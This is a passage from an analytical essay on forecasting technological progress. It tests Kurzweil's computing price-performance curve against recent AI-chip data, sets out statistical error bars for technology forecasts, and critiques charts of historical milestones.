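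On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece exponential did better than the hyperbola in five series, and the hyperbola did better than the double exponential in four, but all the margins were too small to decide between the curves. The fitted curves nearly coincide over the range of the data and diverge sharply after it. The end dates of the hyperbolas were too uncertain to use.

The two-piece exponential matters here because Nordhaus's series has a break in the 1940s. A single jump from slow to fast growth can look like steady acceleration, but it is no reason to expect more acceleration later. Nagy and colleagues expect the two-piece curve to forecast badly because a trend that has changed once may change again. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every curve on the list.

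### The formula against the hardware

Kurzweil could not have fitted his formula to data from after 2001, so those years test it. In a chart that Ponce, a data-visualisation blogger, drew from Epoch AI's figures, the best graphics chip of 2008 delivered about 500 million operations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^11 for $1,000. The formula gives 3 × 10^11, so it was still close. By 2022 the best chip delivered over 50 billion per dollar, roughly 100 times as much. The formula rises 16,000-fold over the same 14 years, so by then the hardware delivered about a hundredth of what the formula predicted.

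By the end of 2025, the gap was wider. The average AI chip provided 88 trillion 16-bit operations per second for $1,000, while the formula gives about 10^17, some 1,200 times more. Even the most cost-effective chip in Epoch AI's data fell short by a factor of about 500. The average chip matched the formula's figure for 2016. Kurzweil's constant dollars probably date from around 2000, but correcting for inflation would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

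His switch to neural-network calculations from 2000 on makes a larger difference. Applying the full hundredfold saving he claimed for them cuts the shortfall at the end of 2025 from a factor of 1,200 to a factor of 12. But this counts much of the saving twice, because the 1,200 figure already uses the fast 16-bit operations of AI chips, which are specialised for neural networks. Counting 32-bit operations, as Our World in Data does, would leave a bigger gap. The fair figure is between 12 and 1,200, probably nearer 1,200.

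Comparing growth rates is cleaner because a fixed change of unit cancels out. Between early 2023 and the end of 2025, average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, while the formula's output rose about ninefold.

Some people still defend the curve. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, adds a $270 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend "essentially unabated". The card gives about 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, less than a hundredth of what Kurzweil's formula predicts for that year. A gap of that size is easy to overlook because the chart covers about twenty powers of ten.

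The post projects that price-performance will improve about tenfold by 2030 on an exponential curve and closer to a thousandfold on an accelerating one. Yet even its own fit, with a doubling time of 0.93 years, gives only about a 200-fold improvement over seven years. Price-performance had improved 2.5-fold by the end of 2025, which matches the tenfold path, while the thousandfold path implies about a 15-fold improvement by then.

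The author attributes recent slow growth to a single paradigm flattening out, and argues that an exponential forecast made at any point in the past century would have been too low ten years later. A commenter who used to design chips gives figures that contradict the second claim. By that count, speed per dollar rose a hundredfold in the six years from 1997 to 2003, but the next hundredfold rise took nine years and the one after that took eleven, so an exponential forecast made in 2003 would have been too high.

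### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, argues that Kurzweil should never have used an exponential. Modis, a physicist who forecasts with logistic curves, holds that all natural growth is logistic and that an exponential is only the early part of a logistic curve. His examples include world population, which he expected to level off at 9 billion, and the cumulative output of US oil wells.

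The early part of a logistic is hard to distinguish from an exponential. The growth rate is c × (1 − V/K), so when V is at 10 percent of the ceiling K, growth is only 10 percent slower than at the start, and V is about 10 percent below the exponential. The early estimates in a computing series are too rough to show so small a gap. At half the ceiling, growth has halved and the exponential is too high by a factor of two. At 90 percent, it is too high by a factor of ten. Getting from 10 to 50 percent takes only 3.2 of the original doubling times, which for AI chips at their current pace would be less than five and a half years. A forecaster therefore gets little warning, and fitting a logistic to the early data doesn't help much, because those data contain almost no information about K.

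Modis also objects to Kurzweil's habit of printing a high correlation beside each fitted curve. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so it would be perfect even if every prediction were double the measured value.

Modis thinks the double exponential is an artefact of dividing one logistic, rising processor performance, by another, falling cost. This could explain some acceleration. A falling logistic starts almost flat and then drops at an increasing percentage rate, so the ratio's growth speeds up for a while. The rate of decline then levels off, and the acceleration ends. But Modis does not fit the two curves to show that this happened.

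Modis uses Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" to locate the ceiling. In Modis's cases, the knee falls at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling, so he concludes that growth after the knee can never exceed a factor of 100. Kurzweil places the knee of computing around now, so by Modis's reasoning the ceiling must be near.

The choice of curve is the weakest part of the case. Modis points out that an exponential has no knee, and his population figure depends on when he assumes the population explosion began. He gets 28 percent if it began in 1950 and 8 percent if it began in the seventeenth century. For Moore's law, he relies on Gordon Moore's remark that the industry would not reach its limits before five more generations. Modis treats these five doublings, a factor of 32, as a maximum, although Moore gave them as a minimum.

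Transistor counts have since passed Modis's limit. Doubling every two years from the Pentium 4's 42 million in 2000 gives about 340 million by 2006, and 30 times that is about 10 billion. Each of the two pieces of silicon in Nvidia's B200 has 104 billion transistors. AI chips are larger than the processors he had in mind, which explains part of the excess but probably not all of it.

Modis later restated the argument in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, which was published with a reply from Kurzweil. Kurzweil answers that only the individual technologies in his chain of paradigms level off. He argues that calculations per second per dollar is a basic measure of information technology, but that transistor counts and internet users are not, because transistor counts belong to one paradigm and internet users are people. He calculates that physics allows a further trillions-fold improvement,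 about as much as computing has already achieved. His chart ran to 2008 and, he writes, had "not shown any slow down". That was fair at the time, since the best graphics chip of 2008 was on his curve.

Modis counters that a chain of S-curves lies inside a larger S-curve that also levels off. This is the main point in dispute, although Kurzweil calls it irrelevant. Suppose each new technology raises the ceiling by a factor R and arrives D years after the last. Over the long run, the chain doubles every D × ln 2 / ln R years. It forms an exponential only if R and D stay roughly constant, and its doubling time shortens only if the gains get bigger or the gaps get shorter. If the gains shrink, the chain flattens, as Modis says. The fact that one technology succeeds another doesn't determine R or D, so the forecaster has to estimate them from past transitions.

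There have been four handovers between Kurzweil's five computing paradigms, and all of them had taken place or begun by about 1960. Integrated circuits, the fifth paradigm, date from around 1958 and have now lasted longer than the other four did in the twentieth century combined. Kurzweil's formula rises by 14 powers of ten between 1900 and 2000, and eight of those come after 1958, within this one paradigm. The evidence for smooth handovers therefore comes from the early decades, where Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's series disagree most.

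### Data that could decide

The curves are easier to tell apart on a plot of growth rate against level, with the level on a logarithmic scale, than on the usual chart of level against time. An exponential appears as a flat line, a double exponential as a rising straight line, and a hyperbola as a curve that bends upward. A logistic stays flat until the level reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, then drops to zero.

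The recent record matches none of these curves well. The commenter counted three hundredfold gains, which took six, nine and eleven years, corresponding to doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. This slowdown is evidence against both the double exponential and the hyperbola. A single logistic doesn't fit either. Even if computing had reached its ceiling in 2023, its level in 2012 was only a hundredth of that ceiling, so growth before 2012 should have been almost unaffected. The second hundredfold gain should have taken six years, like the first, but it took nine. Three intervals are thin evidence, but a slowdown spread over twenty years looks more like a series of improvements, each harder than the last, than like one technology reaching its limit.

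The chained S-curves can be tested with data on the successor technology. If a sixth paradigm is taking over, a new kind of hardware should improve faster per dollar than the old kind before the old kind stalls, and the overall growth rate should then recover. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil said his candidate, three-dimensional circuits, was already appearing in memory chips and image sensors. More than a decade later, the growth rate of AI hardware has not risen to the rate his formula predicts.

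He could answer that the handover is taking longer than expected. Without a time limit, that answer could explain away a slowdown of any length, so anyone who relies on the chain should say in advance how long a pause would count against it. To stop falling further behind his own formula, AI chips would have to improve by 120 percent a year, compared with 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025.

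## Putting honest error bars on the forecast

A fitted curve crosses a threshold in one year, but the data are noisy, so the real quantity may cross it years earlier or later. A forecaster can estimate how far off the date could be by applying the method to old data and comparing its predictions with what happened next. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies, mostly with simple exponentials. The width of their error bars depends heavily on how they treat the noise.

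### Shocks that fade and shocks that last

The usual way to fit an exponential is to plot the logarithm of a technology's cost against time and find the straight line that passes closest to the points. This is a regression:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t.

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and y₀ is its starting value. The drift, μ, is the average change per year, which is negative when costs fall, and e_t is that year's noise. If a shortage makes the product unusually expensive this year, the forecaster expects its cost to be back on the trend line next year.

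The alternative is a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t.

Each year's cost now starts from last year's cost instead of from the line. A shortage raises the whole future path, and the cost returns to its old line only if later shocks (the n_t) happen to cancel the first one. After 20 years, the log cost includes the sum of 20 shocks.

By 2009, for example, expensive materials had pushed the cost of solar power above its long-run trend. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a regression to the data up to that year, so its forecast drops sharply in the first year to return to the trend. A random-walk forecast would have started from the high 2009 cost and declined from there.

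The choice between a regression and a random walk also determines how wide the forecast interval is. Suppose the yearly changes in a technology's log cost have a standard deviation of 0.24, and the forecaster has 38 years of data. With a regression, the 95 percent interval for the cost 20 years ahead runs from about two-thirds of the central forecast to one and a half times it. With a random walk, it runs from a fifteenth of the central forecast to 15 times it.

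Most technology series have only 15 or 20 points, too few for standard statistical tests to tell the two models apart. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond therefore judged the models by their forecasts. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. Nagy and colleagues had used regressions because earlier researchers stated their laws that way and because the errors were more stable. But real forecast errors keep growing with the number of years ahead, as they should in a random walk, while the interval around a regression line widens very little.

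### How fast the errors grow

For the random walk, Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the size of the error. Let K be the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is then

K² × A, where A = τ + τ²/m,

and m is the number of yearly changes that the forecaster used to estimate the drift.

The τ term comes from the τ future shocks, each of which adds K² to the variance. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy changes, so it has a variance of K²/m, and extending the trend for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, error in the estimated trend adds more variance than future shocks do.

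That estimate is also fragile. The average of the yearly changes is the last log cost minus the first, divided by m, because the log costs in between cancel out. In a series of famous computers, one unusual machine at either end would tilt the whole forecast.

The forecaster has to estimate K from the same data, which adds uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve when data are scarce. The 95 percent interval is plus or minus t × K × √A, where t is 2.03 with 37 yearly changes and 2.78 with five.

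### Thousands of forecasts made in hindsight

To test the formula on real technologies, Farmer and Lafond started with 66, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene, milk and Japanese beer, and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. For each of the remaining 53, they picked a past date, estimated the drift and volatility using only the five yearly changes before it, and forecast the later years in the record. They repeated this for each later date. This test, called a hindcast, produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

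A forecast for transistors will miss by more than a forecast for milk. To compare such errors, Farmer and Lafond divided each one by the technology's volatility and by the square root of A. If all technologies follow the same kind of random walk, the rescaled errors should fall on a single distribution across technologies and forecast horizons. They nearly did, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted.

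The likely reason is autocorrelation: a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock, a fraction θ, carry over into the following year. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones at nearly every distance up to 20 years. For long forecasts, this correction multiplies the variance by about

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²) = 1.9,

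which makes the interval nearly 40 percent wider.

The size of the correction is less certain than the need for it. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the errors, but the values they measured for individual technologies averaged only about 0.25. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) applied the same model to solar panels with θ = 0.23, which widens the interval by about 20 percent. Short series give poor estimates of θ, so 0.63 is the safer choice.

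Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the data window, m, from 4 to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant trend. This favours using all the available data, but only if the trend is constant. In Nordhaus's computing series, growth jumped in the 1940s, so an average growth rate across that break would describe neither period.

The forecasts were also slightly biased, with progress tending to be slower than predicted more than about 11 years ahead, although there is little evidence at those horizons. Only nine technologies have series long enough for a 20-year forecast. The US milk series alone accounts for a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts and for every possible hindcast of more than 34 years. Giving each technology equal weight did not materially change the results, but it cannot make up for the lack of long series.

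Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, which matters more for anyone who wants to know whether a trend will last. The dropped technologies include petrol, whose price barely changed, and crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The researchers used each full record to decide which technologies were improving, so their imaginary forecasters worked only on technologies that turned out to improve, which a real forecaster can't know in advance. The 53 remaining records contain several breaks in trend, and the errors reflect them, but the test probably understates how often a promising technology stops improving.

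### From a range of costs to a range of dates

A forecaster of AI wants to know when a quantity will reach a level, not what level it will reach in a given year. As a first approximation, the rule that turns a change of unit into years also works for a forecast error. In natural logarithms, it is

error in the date ≈ error in the log level ÷ yearly drift, ignoring the minus sign.

Take Farmer and Lafond's series for transistors, which has 38 years of data. The drift is −0.50, so the cost of a transistor fell by about 39 percent a year, and the volatility is 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead, ignoring autocorrelation,

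A = 20 + 20²/37 = 30.8, and the interval is 2.03 × 0.24 × √30.8 = 2.7.

An error of 2.7 in the natural logarithm of cost is a factor of 15 in cost. The logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, so the error equals 5.4 years of progress, and the date of reaching the forecast level is uncertain by a little over five years either way. Correcting for autocorrelation raises that uncertainty to about seven years. With only five yearly changes instead of 37, A rises to 100, the interval to 6.7, and the error in the date to about 13 years.

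Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that volatility was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that investment in technology may trade risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The table applies the 20-year calculation to three of their series, again without autocorrelation.

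| Technology | Drift | Volatility | Cost may differ from forecast by a factor of | Date may differ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 15 | 5 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | about 75 | 10 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | about 6 | 17 years |

The price of solar modules is the easiest of the three to forecast, but the date it reaches a given level is the hardest, because slow progress takes many years to make up a small error in price. Fast progress makes dates easier to forecast, but transistors were also unusually steady for how fast they improved. For a technology with the same drift and the volatility typical of that speed, 0.40, the forecast date would have an error of nine years.

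A late arrival can miss the forecast date by much more than an early one, but dividing by the drift gives equal margins on both sides. If progress is slow, the level is still out of reach after 20 years, and the interval keeps widening after that. For transistors, finding when each edge of the interval crosses the level gives a range of 15 to 27 years with the full data and 12 to 53 years with five yearly changes. If the data are too few or too noisy to rule out a drift of zero, the range has no upper limit.

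### Does progress depend on time or on production?

All these forecasts extrapolate by calendar time. The main alternative goes back to Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes in 1936. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production.

Early studies suggested a fall of about 20 percent per doubling, which corresponds to an ω of about −0.33. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimate −0.85, a fall of about 45 percent. A common explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If so, progress should slow when production slows. Under an exponential in time, which researchers in this field call Moore's law for any technology, progress continues regardless of production.

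Nagy and colleagues hindcast six such formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind and slightly worse at long range. A formula for economies of scale, based only on annual production, did worse at short range. Nordhaus's formula, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A good fit followed by poor forecasts is a common result of overfitting, in which extra parameters capture accidents in the old data. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

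The two leading laws perform alike because production tends to grow exponentially. In the typical case of transistors, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.58 a year. Multiplying that by −0.85 gives a yearly fall in log cost of about 0.49, almost exactly the measured rate. As long as production keeps growing like this, the two laws give the same forecast.

Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law under more favorable conditions, treating it as a random walk and supplying the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have. On 51 technologies, it still did only slightly better than Moore's law. They attribute this partly to the fact that cumulative production smooths out fluctuations in annual production, so it grows at a nearly steady rate and is hard to distinguish from a time trend. If annual production grows by 10 percent a year with a volatility of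 10 percent, the yearly growth of cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2 percent.

The learning rate may not be constant either. *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve* (2015) found that costs began to fall faster per doubling in five of eight energy-related technologies and linked the change partly to government programmes that promoted them.

A forecaster can tell the two laws apart only when production departs from exponential growth. World War II provides a test because governments raised output suddenly for reasons unrelated to price. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that a study of the war found evidence that higher demand lowers costs, but also found that cumulative production and a time trend predicted costs about equally well. They still consider the choice between the laws an open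 question.

Their own forecasts show how much could depend on the choice between Moore's law, which ties cost to time, and Wright's law, which ties it to cumulative production. If solar and wind power kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Moore's law puts the cost of solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law with plausible slower growth puts it at $12 to $15. Similarly, if demand for AI chips levelled off, Wright's law would imply a later date for any hardware threshold, but a forecast based only on time would not change.

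### What newer data show

Solar module forecasts can also be checked against actual costs. Farmer and Lafond started from a price of 82 cents per watt in 2013 and a fall of about 10 percent a year, which implies a central forecast of 30 cents for 2023. This was close to the actual 2023 cost, which Baumgärtner and Farmer put at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars. The actual cost also fell within the 95 percent interval, but that is a much weaker success because the interval ran from about 7 cents to $1.30.

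Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen. Those other costs make up more of the total as turbines get cheaper, so wind power should cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall below about $35. A single exponential would have missed this slowdown, so a forecaster should check whether all the parts of a total are getting cheaper before fitting one curve to it. The price of rented computing could reach a floor in the same way, because it includes buildings and electricity.

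About 570 scenarios from the large energy and climate models that governments use clustered much more tightly around their central values than the statistical forecasts did. For solar, 85 percent of the scenarios also projected higher costs than the central statistical forecast, mostly because they started from outdated prices. A spread of scenarios is therefore a poor substitute for a tested error distribution.

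These tests come mostly from one circle of researchers. Farmer took part in all the hindcasts described here, and the main studies draw on the same database. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Baumgärtner and Farmer did not retest the global part of their own model, because they would have learned very little from two short series.

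### Error bars for a brain's worth of computing

The formula can put a range on the date when $1,000 of AI hardware will perform Kurzweil's 20 million billion calculations per second, which is 2039 on a plain exponential. Nvidia's leading AI chips improved 37-fold per dollar between 2016 and 2025, which is a drift of 0.40 a year over nine yearly changes. Two data points are too few to estimate volatility, but 0.32 would be typical at that rate of improvement.

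With these figures and no autocorrelation, the 95 percent range runs from about 2033 to the late 2060s. Changing the shape of the curve moved the same date by only three years. A longer record would narrow the range only if the forecaster believes the older growth rate still applies.

Even this range omits some of the uncertainty. The hindcasts mostly cover the unit cost of products, such as a transistor or a kilogram of plastic, and the main results stop at 20 years, well short of a forecast for 2060 or 2090. The hindcasts also tested forecasts of measured quantities, so the error bars don't include any doubt about the threshold itself.

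## Charts of historical milestones

The series so far have all had a unit, such as calculations per second or dollars per watt. Kurzweil also uses a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which covers the whole history of life and technology and has no unit except time.

A chart of historical milestones plots major events as points on two logarithmic scales. The horizontal position shows how many years ago an event happened, and the height shows how many years passed before the next one. Kurzweil's version starts with the origin of life, two billion years before complex cells, and runs through upright walking, agriculture, writing and printing to the personal computer, which came 14 years before the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. Kurzweil takes this as evidence of continual acceleration, first in biological evolution and then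 in technology.

A line with this slope means that the gap after each event is a fixed share of the event's age. If the share is one half, an event 1,000 years ago leads to others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on without end. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects for his computing curve, although he describes the milestone trend as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a formula to one set of milestones that Kurzweil plots:

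events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

The rate becomes infinite in 2029. That is also Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, though he reached it by another route.

### Who picks the points?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001) offers a mock series of milestones with ever shorter gaps, running from American independence in 1776 through the Civil War and women's suffrage to civil rights, gay rights and animal rights. The series converges on about 1969, when no singularity happened.

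The dispute is about which events belong on the list, more than about their dates. *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, the source notes for Kurzweil's chart, cites geological research for the date of the earliest life, for example.

Suppose a historian lists events that happened 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 years ago. The gaps after the first three are 900, 90 and 9 years, and plotting each gap against the event's age on logarithmic scales gives a straight line. The line is straight because the historian chose one event per power of ten. With two events per power of ten, each gap would be 68 percent of the event's age instead of 90 percent, so the line would be slightly lower but still straight.

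The milestones don't have to be chosen this regularly. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the age of the earlier one, so every point must lie below the diagonal. If the next event comes anywhere from a tenth to nine-tenths of the way to the present, the point is within a factor of ten of the diagonal. On a chart that covers eight or nine powers of ten, such points look like a line with some noise.

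The table in LePoire's *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* comes close to the artificial case. Its 18 transitions are dated 15 billion, 5 billion, 1.5 billion and 500 million years ago, and so on down to 150 and 50 years ago, with two in every power of ten. LePoire presents the table as one possible way to organise history, and the dates are round. Agriculture, for instance, begins 15,000 years ago in this table and about 11,000 years ago in the milestones Korotayev analysed.

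### Do other people's lists escape the problem?

Kurzweil replied to the charge by plotting lists that other people had compiled. His 2005 book shows fifteen, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Plotted together, they form a thicker band along the same line. Kurzweil (2006) stressed that the compilers were not trying to prove or disprove his point, and that most of them did not discuss acceleration.

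Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists answers the charge that he picked the points himself, but the lists are less independent than they look. Fourteen had already appeared in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002) by Modis, the physicist who argued that Kurzweil should have used S-curves. That paper used twelve outside lists and one of Modis's own, and added one by Richard Coren in an appendix. The fifteenth is a later list by Modis. Modis and Coren chose their events in order to study long-run growth.

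The outside authors may also share a habit of dividing recent time more finely. Modis printed all the dates, so readers can check for this. Sagan had scaled the 15 billion years of the universe to a single calendar year, in which a day represents 41 million years and a second represents 475 years. Between 620 million and 41 million years ago, his events come every 38 to 50 million years, or about one per calendar day. In the last 4,800 years, they come every 400 to 500 years, or about one per calendar second. The events accelerate only between these two periods, as the calendar moves from days to seconds, and not within either one. Modis noticed this and suspected that the time units shaped Sagan's choice of events.

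Other lists also have steady stretches. In one from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, successive events from the first animals to the first humans are almost exactly 100 million years apart. Another covers 14 species of human ancestors and relatives over 4.4 million years, with a new species appearing every 330,000 years on average in both halves of the list. In some lists, events do get closer together. One example is a timeline of life on Earth by the biochemist David Nelson, but its last four entries all concern human ancestry, and narrowing the subject from all life to one species naturally brings events closer together.

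The lists include few recent events, which are the ones a forecaster needs most. Only four of the twelve outside lists contain a dated event from the last thousand years. Modis says that only Sagan's list covers the twentieth century, which is one reason he wrote his own.

Korotayev has the best reply to the charge that the pattern is an artefact. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 turning points at about the same time as Modis compiled his. Neither knew of the other's work. They had no sources in common, and Panov relied mostly on Russian scientists. Their events barely match for long periods. Yet when Korotayev fitted a curve to each list, he got almost the same hyperbola, ending in 2029 for Modis's milestones and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about both lists until he saw how closely the two fits agreed.

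Two authors with the same habit of spacing events evenly on a logarithmic scale would also produce this striking agreement. Both wanted a couple of dozen events for a history of billions of years, so their lines have similar heights. The end dates agree because both lists finish with a milestone in 1950 and another in the 1990s. In the fitted formulas, the time from an event to the end is about twice the time from that event to the next, so a gap of 41 or 45 years after 1950 puts the end around the 2030s. The older events hardly affect the result, since moving the end date by 20 years makes no visible difference to an event a million years ago.

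Other calculations of this kind gave dates that had already passed or soon would. Panov's own method put the singularity in 2004, and Sergey Grinchenko, working from a similar series in 2001, put it in 1981. Korotayev interprets his date of around 2029 as roughly the point at which a long acceleration turns into a slowdown, and he does not expect an explosion then.

### A chart drawn in 1800

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, objects to the horizontal axis of Kurzweil's chart. The axis counts years back from today, so the line reaches the present no matter when someone draws it. Kelly writes that Benjamin Franklin could have made the same chart in 1800 and would have concluded that the singularity was happening then. Kurzweil's chart stops some decades before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the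 line showed the singularity arriving immediately.

Kelly slightly overstates the point, because he treats the trend as exponential. If it is hyperbolic, a forecaster can estimate its end date from early events and check that estimate against later ones.

Extrapolating Modis's milestones from 1950 would have produced a poor forecast. In his averaged dates, the industrial revolution comes 314 years after the Renaissance, modern physics, cars and electricity arrive 125 years later, and the transistor, DNA and nuclear energy follow 50 years after that, in 1950. Each gap is 40 percent of the one before. Continuing this pattern would have predicted further milestones in 1970, 1978 and 1981, and infinitely many by 1983. The next milestone in Modis's data is the internet, in 1995.

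### Two curves through the same milestones

Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the same milestones to find out whether the acceleration would last, not to support Kurzweil.

He first plotted all 302 dates from the thirteen lists in a histogram whose time intervals widen logarithmically into the past. He chose the intervals so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and the peaks gave him 28 "canonical milestones". This method averages out disagreements between authors, but it also builds some of the even logarithmic spacing into the data.

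Next he needed a quantity to fit. He wanted to measure complexity, and he concedes that nobody knows how to do that directly. He therefore defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all the milestones are equally important, then

added complexity = constant / years to the next milestone.

The definition makes a milestone's complexity the inverse of the gap before the next one, so a milestone with a 50-year gap counts as twice as complex as one with a 100-year gap. It adds no information about the events beyond the gaps between them.

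Modis fitted his curves against x, the number of the milestone in the sequence, instead of the calendar year. The exponential is

added complexity = e^(0.755x − 23.7),

which makes each gap 47 percent as long as the one before. The other curve is the yearly growth of a logistic, with milestones in place of years:

added complexity = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀))) × (1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))].

This is a bell shape, which peaks at x₀ and falls symmetrically afterwards. M sets its size and α its steepness.

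After the internet, the exponential gives gaps between milestones of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Even if the series continued forever, the gaps would total only 25 years. The logistic gives gaps of 38, 45 and 69 years. Modis preferred the logistic, partly because it fitted better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent, and partly because the exponential would soon put milestones five days apart. He also concluded from the symmetry of the bell curve that the universe is about halfway through its life.

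Both fits were statistically acceptable, and most of the difference between them seems to come from one gap. Modis's dates put 45 years between the milestones of 1950 and 1995, while the exponential predicts about 29 years and the logistic about 42. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as a separate event in this period, but Modis's list does not. Adding it would split the 45 years into two shorter gaps, and the acceleration would appear to continue.

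### Scoring the forecast

Modis returned to the question in an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2020). The exponential curve, counted from 1995, predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he reported that none had occurred. The logistic curve predicted the next one around 2033, and he suggested it might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He took the result as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

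The exponential has failed in its literal form, since it places every future milestone before 2021. But Modis was judging his own forecast, and he had set no rule in advance for what would count as a milestone. A defender of the exponential could nominate the smartphone in 2007, CRISPR gene editing in 2012 and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, all within three years of the forecast dates. Whether these are as important as the transistor is a matter of opinion, as is the importance of everything else on the list.

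In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as the latest milestone, dated to 2023. He now covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the domestication of fire onwards, and expects the next in 2050 to 2052. To get other opinions, he wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates in the sciences. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions to his list. The rest of the 128 events came from Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. Sagan's and Boyer's lists are too old to include today's AI, so the AI milestone must have come from Modis and his colleague, the four scientists or ChatGPT.

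Modis dates each milestone to when society began to feel its effects strongly, which is why AI appears in 2023 instead of the 1950s. However, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) puts social media and big data in the same milestone as AI. Under his dating rule, social media would fall around 2008, which is when the exponential trend predicted a milestone.

### Does AI fit either curve?

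If AI is the next milestone after the internet, the gap between them is 28 years. That is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13, but it is still evidence against the original 2002 logistic. Milestones on that curve are closest together at its peak, where they are about 38 years apart, so no gap should be shorter than that. Modis also placed the peak around 1990 and expected change to slow afterward, but the latest gap is well below the previous one of 45 years.

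The peak moved when he fitted a new logistic. The table includes his fit to Coren's list, which he had treated as independent support. The year for the 2025 fit comes from interpolating between the internet and AI milestones.

| Fit | Milestones | Position of the peak | Year of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coren's list | 13 | 12.83 | about 1860 |
| Modis, 2002 | 28 | 27.89 | about 1990 |
| Modis, 2025 | 14 | 13.75 | about 2016 |

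Each time, the peak falls just before the newest milestone. Kelly's objection therefore applies to the logistic too, since the slowdown always appears to be about to begin. In both of Modis's own fits, the falling half of the bell is extrapolated entirely from data points before the peak, because the newest milestone has no complexity value until the next one arrives.

The same definition explains why Modis keeps changing his mind about AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but in the 2026 paper he expects it to add more. By his definition, AI adds more if the next milestone arrives within 28 years, regardless of what AI systems can do, and his forecasts for that gap range from about 27 to 29 years.

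A forecaster could instead fit curves to AI directly. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, an informal blog post, fits a hyperbola to five AI-related measures and finds that a straight line fits four of them better. Five short series can't settle the matter, but other people can check their numbers.

Progress since 2023 cannot change a milestone chart until someone declares a new milestone. Suppose AI systems reach human level across all cognitive work in the 2030s. Modis could count that as a new milestone, more than ten years before his curve predicts one, or as part of the 2023 milestone, in which case the curve would still fit. His method has no rule for choosing between the two.

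## Life expectancy and other measures of welfare

Unlike the milestone charts, a life-expectancy series has a unit and draws on official statistics, which for some countries go back to 1840 or earlier. Kurzweil also made a dated prediction about life expectancy, writing in 2001 that people would be gaining more than a year of it every year "within ten years".

### What life expectancy measures

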